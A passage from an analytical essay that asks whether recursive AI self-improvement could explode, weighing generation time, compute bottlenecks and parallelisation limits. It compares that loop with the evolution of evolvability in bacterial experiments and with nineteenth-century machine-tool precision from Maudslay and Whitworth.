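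Other loops could relieve some of these shortages. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for chips and data. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine this economic loop with the technological one in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change the outcome as long as automation advances fast enough, but that condition is demanding. It means the ten-day project keeps speeding up if AI soon takes over part of the tenth day, and then most of what is left.

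### How short can a cycle get?

The infinity in the table is usually a sign that something the equation leaves out will take over before capability becomes infinite. Ord argues that one such omission is the generation time. The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain in capability went straight back into research. In practice, a gain can't speed up research until somebody has built the next system.

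Counting in whole cycles greatly changes the result. With very strong feedback (e = 2), a level A that starts at 1 grows by A² each cycle, giving 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but the level remains finite after any number of cycles. In the continuous equation with the same feedback, dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity at the end of the first cycle, when the stepwise loop has only reached 2.

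Ord generalises this. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so the level can't become infinite in finite time however strong the feedback is. Reaching infinity in finite time would require the time per cycle to fall quickly towards zero.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They run on those computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years. The same kind of sum limited the compiler's improvement to 25%, but here it limits the time.

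Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the cycles shorten quickly enough for their total length to have a limit. If the cycles last 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total grows without bound, and capability never becomes infinite even if each cycle multiplies it enormously. If the cycles shorten slightly faster than that, capability can become infinite even if the gain per cycle is small and shrinking.

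Ord doubts that AI's generation time can get close to zero. The loops in AI research run at very different speeds. Redesigning the instructions and tools around a model can take seconds, a better way of training models takes months to produce benefits, and a successor to the machines that print today's chips could take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they would probably run out of improvements if nothing else improved.

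Training is the most important slow step in improving AI software. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. If no run could be shorter than three months, there could be at most four generations a year, and if each was twice as capable as the last, capability would grow at most sixteenfold a year. Developers can already avoid some of the wait by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, and more efficient methods would let them reach a given level of capability with less training. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats months-long training and a fixed supply of computing power as the two main obstacles, and finds plausible ways around both. But nobody has shown how much such workarounds can help.

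Adding AI researchers cannot shorten every improvement cycle. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over, with each round depending on the one before. AI experiments also contain steps that must happen in sequence. More chips allow more experiments to run at once but do not make any one of them finish sooner.

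In Trammell's account, the outcome depends on how quickly people or AIs get better at dividing up research. If this ability grows as fast as the number of AI researchers, it doesn't slow progress. If it grows more slowly than that but faster than the technology they are working on, an explosion is delayed. If it grows more slowly than the technology, automation might raise the growth rate only once. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people because new copies can start with everything the old ones know. That may allow one big jump in the ability to divide up research, but it would not necessarily make that ability keep growing.

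Ord's best guess is that progress starts out exponential at the speed of human research, and that its growth rate then climbs as AI takes over the research and the cycles get shorter. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, Ord expects growth to settle into a much faster exponential, and later to level off as AI approaches some ceiling. The acceleration would be temporary, but that is little comfort, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would, as Ord points out, produce a decade of progress every year.

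His result also limits what we can learn from measuring the feedback elasticity, e. An e of 1.2 this year is some evidence of an explosion to come, and 0.8 is some evidence against one, but neither is conclusive, because e can change and the generation time may stop falling. It may be more useful to know how e has been changing and how much further the generation time could fall than to know the current value of e.

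### Is computing power a bottleneck?

The most debated bottleneck is compute, the processing power needed to run experiments. AI software can improve in days while new chip factories take years to build, so the usual question is whether software progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Some evidence suggests that it could. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of the "returns to research effort" between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. A value above 1 means that progress accelerates once AI does all the research, provided that nothing else limits it.

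Compute and research labour are substitutes if careful thought about which experiments to run can replace some of the experiments. In that case, many more AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. If every good idea needs a large test, the two are complements, and the added researchers would mostly wait for the same machines. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out which is true from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so how strongly the companies shifted towards compute should indicate how easily one replaces the other.

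Their first estimate of this elasticity of substitution was 2.58. A value above 1 means that researchers and compute are substitutes, so this estimate suggests that compute would not be a hard limit. For a second estimate, they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Each experiment then became more expensive even though computing became cheaper, and the estimate fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. In that case, an explosion would require discoveries to become so much easier as AI advances that even a constant number of human researchers could produce one. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

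The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on an assumption that they can't test. The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no research compute figures for most of the companies, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had been constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

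Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that limited compute will not slow the loop early on. Sceptics often borrow estimates from other industries. One from American manufacturing would imply that even unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could make AI software improve only about six times as fast as today. Forethought finds any limit below ten times today's pace implausible, because such researchers could choose better experiments, stop bad ones early and learn more from small ones. The manufacturing estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. And as algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments at a given level of capability.

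A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that greater efficiency doesn't allow more of them. Forethought responds that the number of such experiments the world's chips could run fell over the previous decade, because the largest models grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is a good reason to doubt the most pessimistic view, but companies were also hiring more researchers and training ever larger models during those years, and some of the improvements in algorithms worked best at large scale. The record therefore can't show how fast algorithms would have improved if the supply of compute had stood still, which is the situation the argument is about.

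Forethought's best guess is that limited compute will slow progress only after efficiency has improved by several factors of ten. It puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain within a year, on existing hardware, at 10–40%. The range is wide because the best evidence so far is compatible with almost any outcome. An experiment that randomly assigned research teams different amounts of labour and compute would help more than reanalysing existing data, though Cunningham and colleagues warn that it would be expensive.

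### Four questions for any precedent

Evolution, toolmaking, chip design and self-modifying programs all contain feedback of some kind. Four questions help us judge how good a precedent each is for AI.

1. What feeds back? In the compiler it is running speed, and in the pile it is neutrons. Feedback that reaches the meta level makes a closer precedent for recursive self-improvement.

2. What stays fixed? In the compiler it is the set of techniques. In other cases the fixed part might be a human brain, a supply of materials or a test of success, and it is the first place to look for a bottleneck.

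3. How long does a cycle take, and has it been getting shorter? A process with a k well above 1 can still be slow if each generation lasts twenty years.

4. Did growth accelerate? A rising total does not count, and neither does steady exponential growth. The growth rate itself has to have risen, and for reasons other than a growing supply of people, money or machines from outside the loop.

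## Does evolution improve its own ability to evolve?

Yudkowsky describes natural selection as a process that improves organisms while hardly changing itself, with cells and sex among the few exceptions. Since the 1990s, biologists have taken a growing interest in how evolvability, the capacity of a population or lineage to produce heritable variation that selection can use, might itself evolve (Pelabon, Sztepanacz and colleagues, 2025). How fast a population adapts depends partly on its mutation rate, how its genes mix and how its embryos develop. All three depend on genes, so they can evolve too. If evolution increases evolvability, it contains a loop that improves the process of improvement itself.

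Living things usually survive small random changes and occasionally benefit from them. This is puzzling because a few random changes to a computer program or a hospital's working procedures would probably be catastrophic, as Bullock (2006) points out in *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology*. The zoologist Richard Dawkins used a computer program, which Bullock also describes, to explore whether evolution improves its own ability to evolve. He presented it in 1987 at a workshop at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in a paper called "The evolution of evolvability". The program showed the user nine line drawings called biomorphs. The user chose one, the program drew nine random variants of it, and the user chose again. Over many rounds, the drawings came to suit the user's taste.

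Dawkins could only breed drawings that the program's rules of growth allowed. When he wanted something new, such as colour, he had to add genes for it himself. In *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, he recalls that a later program, which he wrote with the Apple programmer Ted Kaehler, did not need a programmer to do this. It grew segmented creatures, loosely modelled on insects and their relatives, and the mutations that opened up new kinds of body arose inside the program.

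Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, compared biology with evolutionary computing, in which programmers apply mutation, recombination and selection to artificial designs. These methods did not always improve complex systems such as computer programs or chip designs. Selection can only work if random changes have a reasonable chance of being useful, which depends on how genetic changes alter the finished organism or design. In living things, random changes evidently do have that chance, which raises the question of whether evolution itself is the reason.

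### Genes that raise the mutation rate

The best-known experiment on this question is the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE). Since 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski and his colleagues have let twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolve separately from one ancestor. In three populations, mutation rates rose about a hundredfold, after some 2,500, 3,000 and 8,500 generations (Sniegowski 2017). Sniegowski, Lenski and others first reported this result in 1997. By generation 50,000, six of the twelve populations had evolved such high rates.

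The LTEE's *Changing Mutation Rates* explains how this happens. A bacterium copies its DNA when it divides, and repair enzymes correct most of the errors. If a mutation breaks one of the repair genes, the cell and its descendants become "mutators", which mutate about 100 times as often. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so a higher mutation rate lowers fitness. But the ancestor made only about one error in every 2,000 divisions, so even a mutator copies its whole genome perfectly about 95% of the time, and its fitness falls by only about 1%.

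That 1% keeps mutators rare but doesn't eliminate them, because repair genes keep breaking in other cells. Suppose one cell in 2,000 is a mutator when a mutation arises that is useful enough to take over the population. Each mutator is 100 times as likely as a normal cell to produce that mutation, so the chance that it arises in a mutator is about 5%. If it does, the mutator's broken repair gene spreads too, because bacteria that reproduce without sex pass on their genomes whole. The chance that 14 such mutations all arise in normal cells is 0.95^14, or 49%, so after 14 takeovers the odds are slightly better than even that at least one began in a mutator.

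Mutators are hard to displace once they become common. When they make up 1% of the population, they have an even chance of producing the next lineage to take over, and at 50% the odds are 100 to 1 in their favour.

Here, a product of evolution has changed the supply of variation on which evolution depends. But the broken gene spread because it was in the same cell as a mutation that was already useful, not because faster adaptation would be useful later.

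Mutator populations in the LTEE tend to adapt faster than the others, according to *Idiosyncratic Purifying Selection on Metabolic Enzymes in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, but very high mutation rates can slow adaptation. Shibai, Izutsu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative analysis of relationship between mutation rate and speed of adaptation*, built twelve strains of *E. coli* with mutation rates from about 6 to 400 times normal. They exposed these and an unmodified strain to five antibiotics, using four populations for each combination of strain and drug. Over nine days, or about 70 generations, strains with higher mutation rates generally became resistant faster, but under two of the drugs the strain with the highest rate adapted significantly more slowly than the strains with the next-highest rates. It also grew poorly, and the researchers could not tell whether harmful mutations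 or some other effect of its missing genes was responsible. Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018), in *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, tested four mutation rates over 3,000 generations and also found that the strain with the highest rate did not adapt best.

Selection can also bring a raised mutation rate back down. Once a population has found most of the large improvements, a mutator gains less from its extra mutations, and its 1% loss of fitness matters more. In one LTEE population, two lineages independently cut their raised mutation rate by about half, which reduced the loss to about 0.5%.

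### Sex and selection

Sex changes evolution by mixing genes from two parents. When two useful mutations arise in different cells of an asexual population, their lineages compete, and if one wins, the other's mutation is lost. With recombination, some offspring inherit both. Recombination can also separate a useful mutation from a harmful one in the same cell, which would otherwise have to spread or disappear together.

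Researchers have observed both effects in baker's yeast, which can reproduce with or without sex. They let six populations mate every 90 generations and kept twelve others asexual. After about 1,000 generations, the populations that mated had adapted significantly faster. To find out why, they sequenced four populations of each kind every 90 generations. In the asexual populations, groups of unrelated mutations became more or less common together, and some harmful mutations spread to every cell because they were in the same genome as useful ones. In the sexual populations, each mutation spread or disappeared largely independently of the others, and the researchers found no harmful mutation that had spread to every cell. Fewer mutations spread that far in the sexual populations, but a larger share of those that did were useful.

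This is good evidence that sex makes natural selection more efficient, but it is not evidence that sex evolved for that reason, because the researchers decided which populations would mate.

Sex also interferes with mutators. As *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast* explains, recombination should separate a mutator gene from the useful mutations it causes. The gene can then no longer spread with them, but it keeps producing harmful mutations, so selection should remove it. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* mentions laboratory *E. coli* that researchers engineered to have both recombination and raised mutation rates, and these adapted faster than ordinary populations. That combination would be hard for natural selection to maintain, however useful it was, because selection can't preserve a gene for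 benefits it might produce later.

### Changing one part without breaking the others

Many genes affect several traits at once. A mutation that improves an animal's jaw is of little use if it also deforms the ear. In a modular body, most genes affect only one part or one function, so each part can change without damaging the rest.

Suppose a mutation improves one part of the body but has an independent 50% chance of harming each other part it affects. If it affects no other parts, it is always an improvement. If it affects ten others, the chance that it harms none of them is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. A lineage with a modular body, in which mutations tend to affect few parts, could therefore adapt much faster at the same mutation rate.

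To test whether selection could produce a helpful arrangement of genes, Draghi and Wagner (2008) built a computer model of a developing organism in which the side effects of each gene could evolve. When the environment kept changing, selection favoured the pattern of side effects that made the organisms most evolvable. More evolvable mutants had a better chance of taking over, and less evolvable mutants seldom invaded a population that was already highly evolvable. The model shows that selection can favour such a pattern, but not that real animals acquired their modular bodies this way.

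Laboratory work on proteins supports a related idea, that tolerance of mutations can make later evolution easier. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment in which researchers put a yellow fluorescent protein under strong selection and then selected for a new colour. The strong selection produced proteins that folded more reliably and so tolerated more mutations, and these proteins evolved the new colour faster. Their greater evolvability was a side effect of selection for something else.

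### Bacteria that won from behind

A lineage can also adapt further than its rivals without mutating any faster. In *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues took four bacteria from a frozen generation-500 sample of one LTEE population, two from the lineage that later took over and two from lineages that died out. The eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers. If that gap had stayed the same, the winners would have gone extinct in about 350 generations.

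To find out whether the winners had just been lucky, Woods and colleagues started ten new populations from each of the four bacteria and let them evolve for 883 generations, about as long as the two types had originally coexisted. The winners' first useful mutations increased fitness by 1.8 percentage points more than the losers' did, but the winners were still about 4.5% behind. After further mutations, they finished about 2.1% ahead on average, though not every descendant of a winner could beat every descendant of a loser.

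A gene called *topA*, which affects how tightly DNA coils, was part of the explanation. The winners and losers both had a useful mutation in it, at neighbouring positions, but the losers' version removed almost all the benefit of later mutations in another gene, *spoT*. Six of the twenty replayed winner populations had acquired *spoT* mutations, compared with none of the twenty loser populations. When the researchers inserted a *spoT* mutation, it gave a large advantage to a winner but no significant advantage to a loser. The mutation rates do not seem to have differed. Four sequenced descendants of the winners had 16 new mutations in all, and four descendants of the losers had 15.

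Woods and colleagues call this second-order selection, meaning selection for the potential to produce fitter descendants. The effect is real, but competition between the lineages only preserved an existing capacity to adapt, whereas an improvement loop would have to add to that capacity. The losers had become worse at evolving in this respect, but the winners had not become better, since the *spoT* mutation was about as useful with the winners' version of *topA* as it was in the original ancestor.

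### Selecting for evolvability directly

Andreas Wagner (2022), a biologist at the University of Zurich, wrote that there was still little experimental evidence on whether selection could build evolvability. *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) provided some evidence by making the survival of bacterial lineages depend on their ability to evolve.

The researchers used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that can form a floating mat by producing large amounts of cellulose. Once a mat exists, mutants that live in it without making cellulose do better. When these mutants use up the oxygen in the liquid below, mat-makers have the advantage again. Each lineage had to evolve back and forth between the two types, with six days to lose the mat-making trait and three days to regain it. The researchers started every round from a single colony of one type, so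 the other type had to arise again by mutation. If it didn't, they declared the lineage extinct and replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. They ran four groups of eight lineages.

One group died out at the 48th switch. Two others evolved mutators, with mutation rates about 300 and 350 times normal across the whole genome. The last group survived all 80 switches and evolved something more precise.

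The researchers recorded 548 mutations in 84 genes across the lineages, but over time the mutations became concentrated in one regulatory gene. A sequence of seven DNA letters near its start had doubled. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so seven extra letters change how everything after them is read and disable the gene. Repeated sequences are also easy to miscopy, because the two strands of DNA can separate and rejoin one repeat out of place. The next error would often delete the extra copy and make the gene work again, so the sequence acted as a genetic switch that turned the mat-making trait on and off. With six copies of the sequence, the rate of such errors in this gene was about 10,000 times the ancestor's, while the mutation rate elsewhere stayed normal. The share of lineages that went extinct each time the trait had to change fell from 26% to 10%.

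This is a better design than a general mutator because it concentrates the extra mutations where they are useful. Before the doubling became common, a series of other mutations had increased the gene's activity about thirtyfold, which made copying errors in it more likely. Each had spread because it helped the bacteria make the switch they needed at the time.

In the main experiment, the switch did not keep speeding itself up, even though repeated sequences tend to produce more repeats. Every lineage that had gained extra copies eventually went back to one, probably because large populations and several days per round made a faster switch unnecessary. The improvement continued only when Barnett and colleagues made the test harder. They started 32 lineages with one extra copy, cut their population size by a factor of 30 and gave them only a day to switch. After ten switches, the survivors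 had an average of eight extra copies, and some had 16.

The benefit extended a little beyond the switch. When lineages lost the mat-making trait through a change in the number of repeats, 21% of the losses came with other new mutations, compared with 6% of losses that happened in other ways. At least some of these mutations were useful. Bacteria that switch early have more time left to adapt in other respects.

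### Is evolvability just a by-product?

Some biologists doubt that selection favours evolvability because selection acts on present differences in survival and reproduction. A gene that will help in a thousand generations can disappear long before then. Even if lineages compete on how well they adapt, this competition is usually much weaker than competition between individuals. In *Is evolvability evolvable?*, Pigliucci discusses the possibility that evolvability is instead a by-product of other evolutionary processes.

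The evidence on mutation rates mostly supports the sceptics. *Mutation bias and GC content shape antimutator invasions* explains that selection should generally push these rates as low as an organism can manage, since most mutations that have an effect are harmful. Mutators, which have unusually high mutation rates, do well only when selection is strong, recombination is rare and chance plays a small part. Even then, their populations should return to lower rates once the pressure eases.

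Mutation rates vary about a thousandfold between species. The biologist Michael Lynch's drift-barrier hypothesis explains this variation without assuming that evolution has adjusted each rate to a useful value. It holds that selection lowers the mutation rate until a further reduction would bring too small a benefit to outweigh luck in which organisms survive. Luck matters less in large populations, so they should reach lower rates, and they do. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* calls the hypothesis the best explanation so far. It also reports that some bacteria that had lost a DNA-repair system quickly evolved lower mutation rates by other means.

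Sceptics can account for most of the other examples too. Mutators spread with mutations that are already useful, and the *topA* experiment involved a loss of evolvability in one type more than a gain in the other. Barnett's bacteria are harder to explain. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* presents them as proof that evolvability is not just a by-product. That is fair for these bacteria, but Barnett and colleagues call their selection regime "contrived" and expect such strict conditions to be limited in nature. They think disease-causing bacteria may be an exception, because an immune system repeatedly kills the lineages that fail to change. The genomes of such bacteria contain many similar genetic switches.

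Mutations that increase evolvability also have to exist before selection can favour them. In *Evolvability-enhancing mutations in the fitness landscapes of an RNA and a protein*, Wagner (2023) searched data on one protein and one RNA molecule for mutations that make later ones more likely to be useful. A small fraction of the mutations had this effect.

The computer scientist Richard Watson and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry have a different answer to the objection that evolution can't plan ahead. They compare evolution with learning. Someone who has learned to read many people's handwriting can read a new letter without having foreseen it, because it resembles the old ones. Similarly, if evolution keeps meeting similar conditions, selection can alter how genes interact so that random mutations more often produce the kinds of body that succeeded before. Watson, Mills and colleagues write that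 the mechanisms of variation, selection and inheritance "are not fixed over evolutionary time". Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, find more than one way for populations to become evolvable in changing environments.

Barnett's experiment fits this account well. The bacteria faced the same two demands repeatedly, and their mutations became concentrated in the part of the genome where they had been useful before. This required no foresight, and the early steps were immediately beneficial. The sceptics therefore seem to be right about the mutation rates of most species, but wrong if they mean that selection can never build evolvability. The comparison with learning also suggests that the result may be narrow, because a switch that evolved for two recurring conditions may be little help with a third.

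### How good a precedent is it?

In these experiments, DNA-repair genes, recombination and the way genes interact affect how evolution proceeds, and all three are themselves products of evolution. The feedback therefore reaches the meta level, the process of evolution itself, which is less protected than Yudkowsky's short list of exceptions suggests. A process that produces improvements can be improved by its own products without anyone intending it.

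Evolution's search remains blind. Even in Barnett's bacteria, mutations arose by copying errors, and selection kept those that worked at the time. No organism examined how its lineage was evolving and deliberately changed the process. This is the largest difference from an AI laboratory, where people, and increasingly AI systems, look for better research methods on purpose.

Evolution is also slow to improve its own ability to evolve. The LTEE has run at about 2,000 generations a year, but the first three mutator populations took from about 15 months to more than four years to appear. Barnett's experiment lasted three years. The growing repeats are the only case here in which one increase in evolvability clearly made the next more likely, and they stopped growing when the test was easy.

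Fitness gains in the LTEE slowed over time. Sniegowski reports that fitness rose by an average of 37% in the first 2,000 generations and had reached 70% after 20,000, so the average gain per generation in the later period was about a tenth of the earlier rate. Barrick, Yu and colleagues found that adaptation in one population slowed sharply even though mutations accumulated at a nearly constant rate for 20,000 generations. This slowing is common in microbes and is known as the "rule of declining adaptability". *Idiosyncratic evolvability among single-point ribosomal mutants towards multi-aminoglycoside resistance* (Sánchez-Maroto, Devin and colleagues, 2025) reports a new form of it, in which fitter bacteria acquired useful mutations more often but each one helped less.

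A higher mutation rate, like more chips in an AI laboratory, speeds up progress, but the easy improvements still run out. The slowdown in the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) may reflect its constant environment more than evolution in general, because the bacteria can only become so good at living in the same conditions.

None of these experiments shows how quickly an improvement loop would run if the changes were aimed at improving the process. Barnett's comes closest because the researchers deliberately rewarded evolvability, but they still had to wait for the right mutations. A geneticist who already understood the switch could have inserted the repeats directly. The overall time saved would depend on how long it takes to understand the switch, which experiments on bacteria can't show.

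## What happened when tools were used to make better tools?

Unlike bacteria, engineers can see what is wrong with a machine and set out to build a better one. Their machines also form an improvement loop, because a lathe consists largely of metal parts cut on other machines. These machines became far more accurate in the nineteenth century, even though a machine tends to pass its own errors on to whatever it makes. If nothing had corrected those errors, each generation of machines would have been slightly worse than the last.

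### How three rough plates become flat

A machine tool needs flat surfaces to guide its moving parts. To make one, a fitter smears coloured grease on a plate that he knows is flat, rubs the new surface against it, and scrapes down the high spots, which have picked up the colour. This method requires a plate that is already flat, so somebody must have made the first one some other way.

A fitter trying to make flat plates can rub two rough ones together and scrape them until they touch everywhere, and still end up with one that bulges and one with a matching hollow. Charles Holtzapffel's *Turning and Mechanical Manipulation*, a workshop manual of the 1840s, explains how a third plate exposes the error.

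Suppose plate A has a hollow two thousandths of an inch deep in the middle, and plate B has a bulge of the same size, so they fit together perfectly. The fitter scrapes plate C until it also fits A, which gives C the same bulge as B. When he puts B against C, the bulges meet and leave a gap of four thousandths around the edge. He scrapes the middle of both until they fit, trying to take the same amount off each, but he won't manage this exactly. If he removes 2.3 thousandths from B and 1.7 from C, B ends up with a hollow of 0.3 and C with a bulge of 0.3. The error is now less than a sixth of what it was. He then fits A to one of them, tests A against the other, and repeats the process.

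Algebra shows why this works. Let a, b and c be the heights of the bulges on plates A, B and C, with a hollow counting as negative. Two plates fit when their heights add up to zero. B and C both fit A, so a + b = 0 and a + c = 0, and therefore b = c. But B and C also fit each other, so b + c = 0. All three heights must therefore be zero.

The fitter needs no flat reference, and his scraper is a crude hand tool. The accuracy comes from comparing the surfaces with one another. Holtzapffel starts with only three strips of mahogany and a joiner's plane. After three or four rounds of comparison, the strips are straight enough to help make three steel straight-edges, which then help to make the plates. *The testing of plane surfaces*, a paper from 1912, still describes working in threes as the only way to make a true plane from scratch.

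The test can miss a twist, as *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces* demonstrates with three pieces of paper. All three plates may have the same slight twist, with two opposite corners high and the other two low. Turning one plate over to lay it on another then puts its high corners against the other's low ones, so every pair fits even though none of the plates is flat. The fitter can catch this error by giving one of the square plates a quarter turn, which puts high corners against high corners. More rounds of scraping won't remove the twist if he never thinks to do this.

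Engineers usually credit the method to Joseph Whitworth, who described it to a scientific meeting in Glasgow in 1840. Whitworth had earlier worked for Henry Maudslay in London, and James Nasmyth, another former employee, recalled that Maudslay's workshop already made its plates in threes. Cantrell (2002), in *Henry Maudslay and the Pioneers of the Machine Age*, suspects that Maudslay's plates were less accurate and that he may have set Whitworth the challenge of improving them. In his own account, which Grace's Guide quotes, Whitworth instead emphasizes his switch from grinding the plates to scraping them, which let him remove metal exactly where the test showed a high spot.

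### Better screws from worse ones

Maudslay was best known for his screws. A screw-cutting lathe turns a metal bar while a master screw, called the lead screw, moves a cutting tool steadily along it. If the lead screw's thread is uneven, the new thread will be uneven in the same places.

Before Maudslay, mechanics mostly cut screws by hand with files and chisels, and each nut fitted only its own bolt. Today in Science History's *Henry Maudslay*, which reproduces a chapter from a 1916 history of toolmaking, describes how he made his first lead screws. He pressed a slanted knife against a rotating cylinder of wood or soft metal, and the knife's angle made it travel along the cylinder and trace a spiral. He made hundreds of screws this way and put the best into his first screw-cutting lathe, in about 1797. By about 1800 he had a lathe whose 28 interchangeable gear wheels let it cut threads of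 many spacings from one lead screw.

Maudslay also found ways to reduce the errors that the lathe copied from its lead screw. According to *Maudslay's Methods Of Originating Screws*, he turned the lead screw end for end and used different parts of it. Sometimes he ran two lead screws side by side, joined their nuts with a bar, and let the middle of the bar move the cutting tool. If one screw was two thousandths of an inch ahead of its correct position and the other was one thousandth behind, the tool was only half a thousandth ahead. This averaging removes much of the error that differs between the screws, but none of the error they share.

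A long nut has a similar effect because it rests on many threads at once. Maudslay's most impressive screw was five feet long with 50 threads to the inch, and its foot-long nut gripped 600 of them. Instrument makers used it to mark the scales of astronomical instruments, with divisions so fine that they were visible only under a microscope.

An accurate screw can also be used to measure. Maudslay's workshop had a micrometer called the Lord Chancellor, because it settled all disputes about size. Its screw had 100 threads to the inch, so one full turn moved its jaws by a hundredth of an inch, and its dial divided each turn into 100 parts. A workman could therefore measure to a ten-thousandth of an inch and find errors in new screws that had previously been too small to detect.

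This is feedback at the meta level, because engineers use the micrometer and the flat plate to test and correct new machines. The photocopy objection also fails here, because Maudslay compared many screws, kept the best and averaged out some of their errors, whereas a photocopier makes one copy from one original.

### How much did precision improve?

A lathe built in Maudslay's workshop around 1804, which Google Arts & Culture calls the oldest precision machine tool of industrial capacity, could work to within several thousandths of an inch. According to the Linda Hall Library, Maudslay's flat surfaces were accurate to about a thousandth of an inch, and Whitworth's were a hundred times flatter. In 1856 Whitworth exhibited a machine that he said could detect a difference in length of a millionth of an inch, a hundred times smaller than the smallest difference shown on the dial of Maudslay's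 micrometer, the Lord Chancellor.

These numbers don't belong on a single curve because flatness, the smallest mark on a dial and the accuracy of finished work are different measures that need not improve together. Ordinary workshops couldn't use the machine that measured to a millionth of an inch. The model that Whitworth produced for them in 1871 measured to one forty-thousandth of an inch, according to the Science Museum Group's *Whitworth's workshop length measuring machine*.

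In *Joseph Whitworth*, Smiles repeats figures that Whitworth gave in 1856. Thirty years earlier, the labour to flatten a square foot of cast iron by hand had cost 12 shillings, or 144 pence. By 1856 it cost less than a penny with a planing machine. The cost had therefore halved about every four years, which is fast even for modern technology. Whitworth sold planing machines and chose the example himself, so it is probably one of the most flattering available.

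His other example was a piece of printing cotton, whose price had fallen from 30 shillings and sixpence to 3 shillings and ninepence. This is an eightfold fall, far smaller than 144-fold. Presumably much of the cost of cloth lay in things that a planing machine couldn't make cheaper, such as raw cotton, so an enormous gain in one step of production led to a much smaller gain in the product.

### From guns to bicycles

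Rosenberg (1963), in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, studied how the loop of using tools to make better tools ran through American industry. Guns, sewing machines and bicycles have different uses, but their makers all have to turn, drill, mill and grind metal to close tolerances. Rosenberg called this technological convergence. It meant that toolmakers who solved a problem for one trade could sell the solution to another.

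Gun factories developed the milling machine, which shapes metal with a rotating toothed cutter, and the turret lathe, which holds several cutting tools on a revolving head so the operator can switch quickly between them. Sewing-machine makers adopted both. In 1878 Albert Pope produced his first Columbia bicycles in a corner of a sewing-machine factory. Bicycles needed ball bearings with perfectly round, identical balls. Only grinding machines could make the balls accurately enough. The turret lathes that bicycle makers used for wheel hubs then turned out to be good for making locomotive crankpins. After 1900 the car industry, which many bicycle firms had joined, became the toolmakers' largest customer and bought 25 to 30 per cent of their output.

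Machine designers also took ideas from the products that machines made. The Colt revolver's parts sit around a central axis, and the designers of the main machines in the revolver's factory seem to have copied this layout. Machine tool designers could also borrow many successful mechanisms from car makers.

In *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*, Thomson (2010) describes how this happened at Brown and Sharpe, a Rhode Island firm that made both sewing machines and machine tools. During the Civil War, the superintendent of a nearby gun factory noticed that workers were making twist drills by hand and asked Joseph Brown to mechanise the job. Brown developed the universal milling machine, a tool for making tools, which was so versatile that firms in many trades bought it.

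The firm's workers spread its methods even further. Thomson traced 106 prominent ones and found that almost 70 per cent of them left for other companies. The 106 workers received 872 patents after joining Brown and Sharpe, but the firm used only about a fifth of them, so most of the inventions benefited somebody else. This is bad for a firm that hopes to get ahead of its rivals by improving its own tools, but good for the industry, and it is a real example of the shared loop that Burtsev describes for AI laboratories.

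### Did growth accelerate?

American firms used almost no machine tools in 1820 and about a million in 1930. McDougall (1966) warns in *Machine Tool Output, 1861–1910* that the output data for the years in between are very poor, but Thomson counted patents for metalworking lathes, the most common type of machine tool. The last column below shows his patent counts divided by the number of machinists in the American workforce.

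| Period | Lathe patents a year | Machinists | Patents a year per 1,000 machinists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1856–65 | 8.8 | 52,900 | 0.17 |
| 1870–71 | 24.5 | 54,800 | 0.45 |
| 1880–81 | 21.5 | 101,100 | 0.21 |
| 1890–91 | 54.0 | 186,800 | 0.29 |
| 1900–01 | 55.5 | 283,300 | 0.20 |
| 1910–11 | 70.0 | 479,000 | 0.15 |
| 1920–21 | 91.5 | 839,600 | 0.11 |

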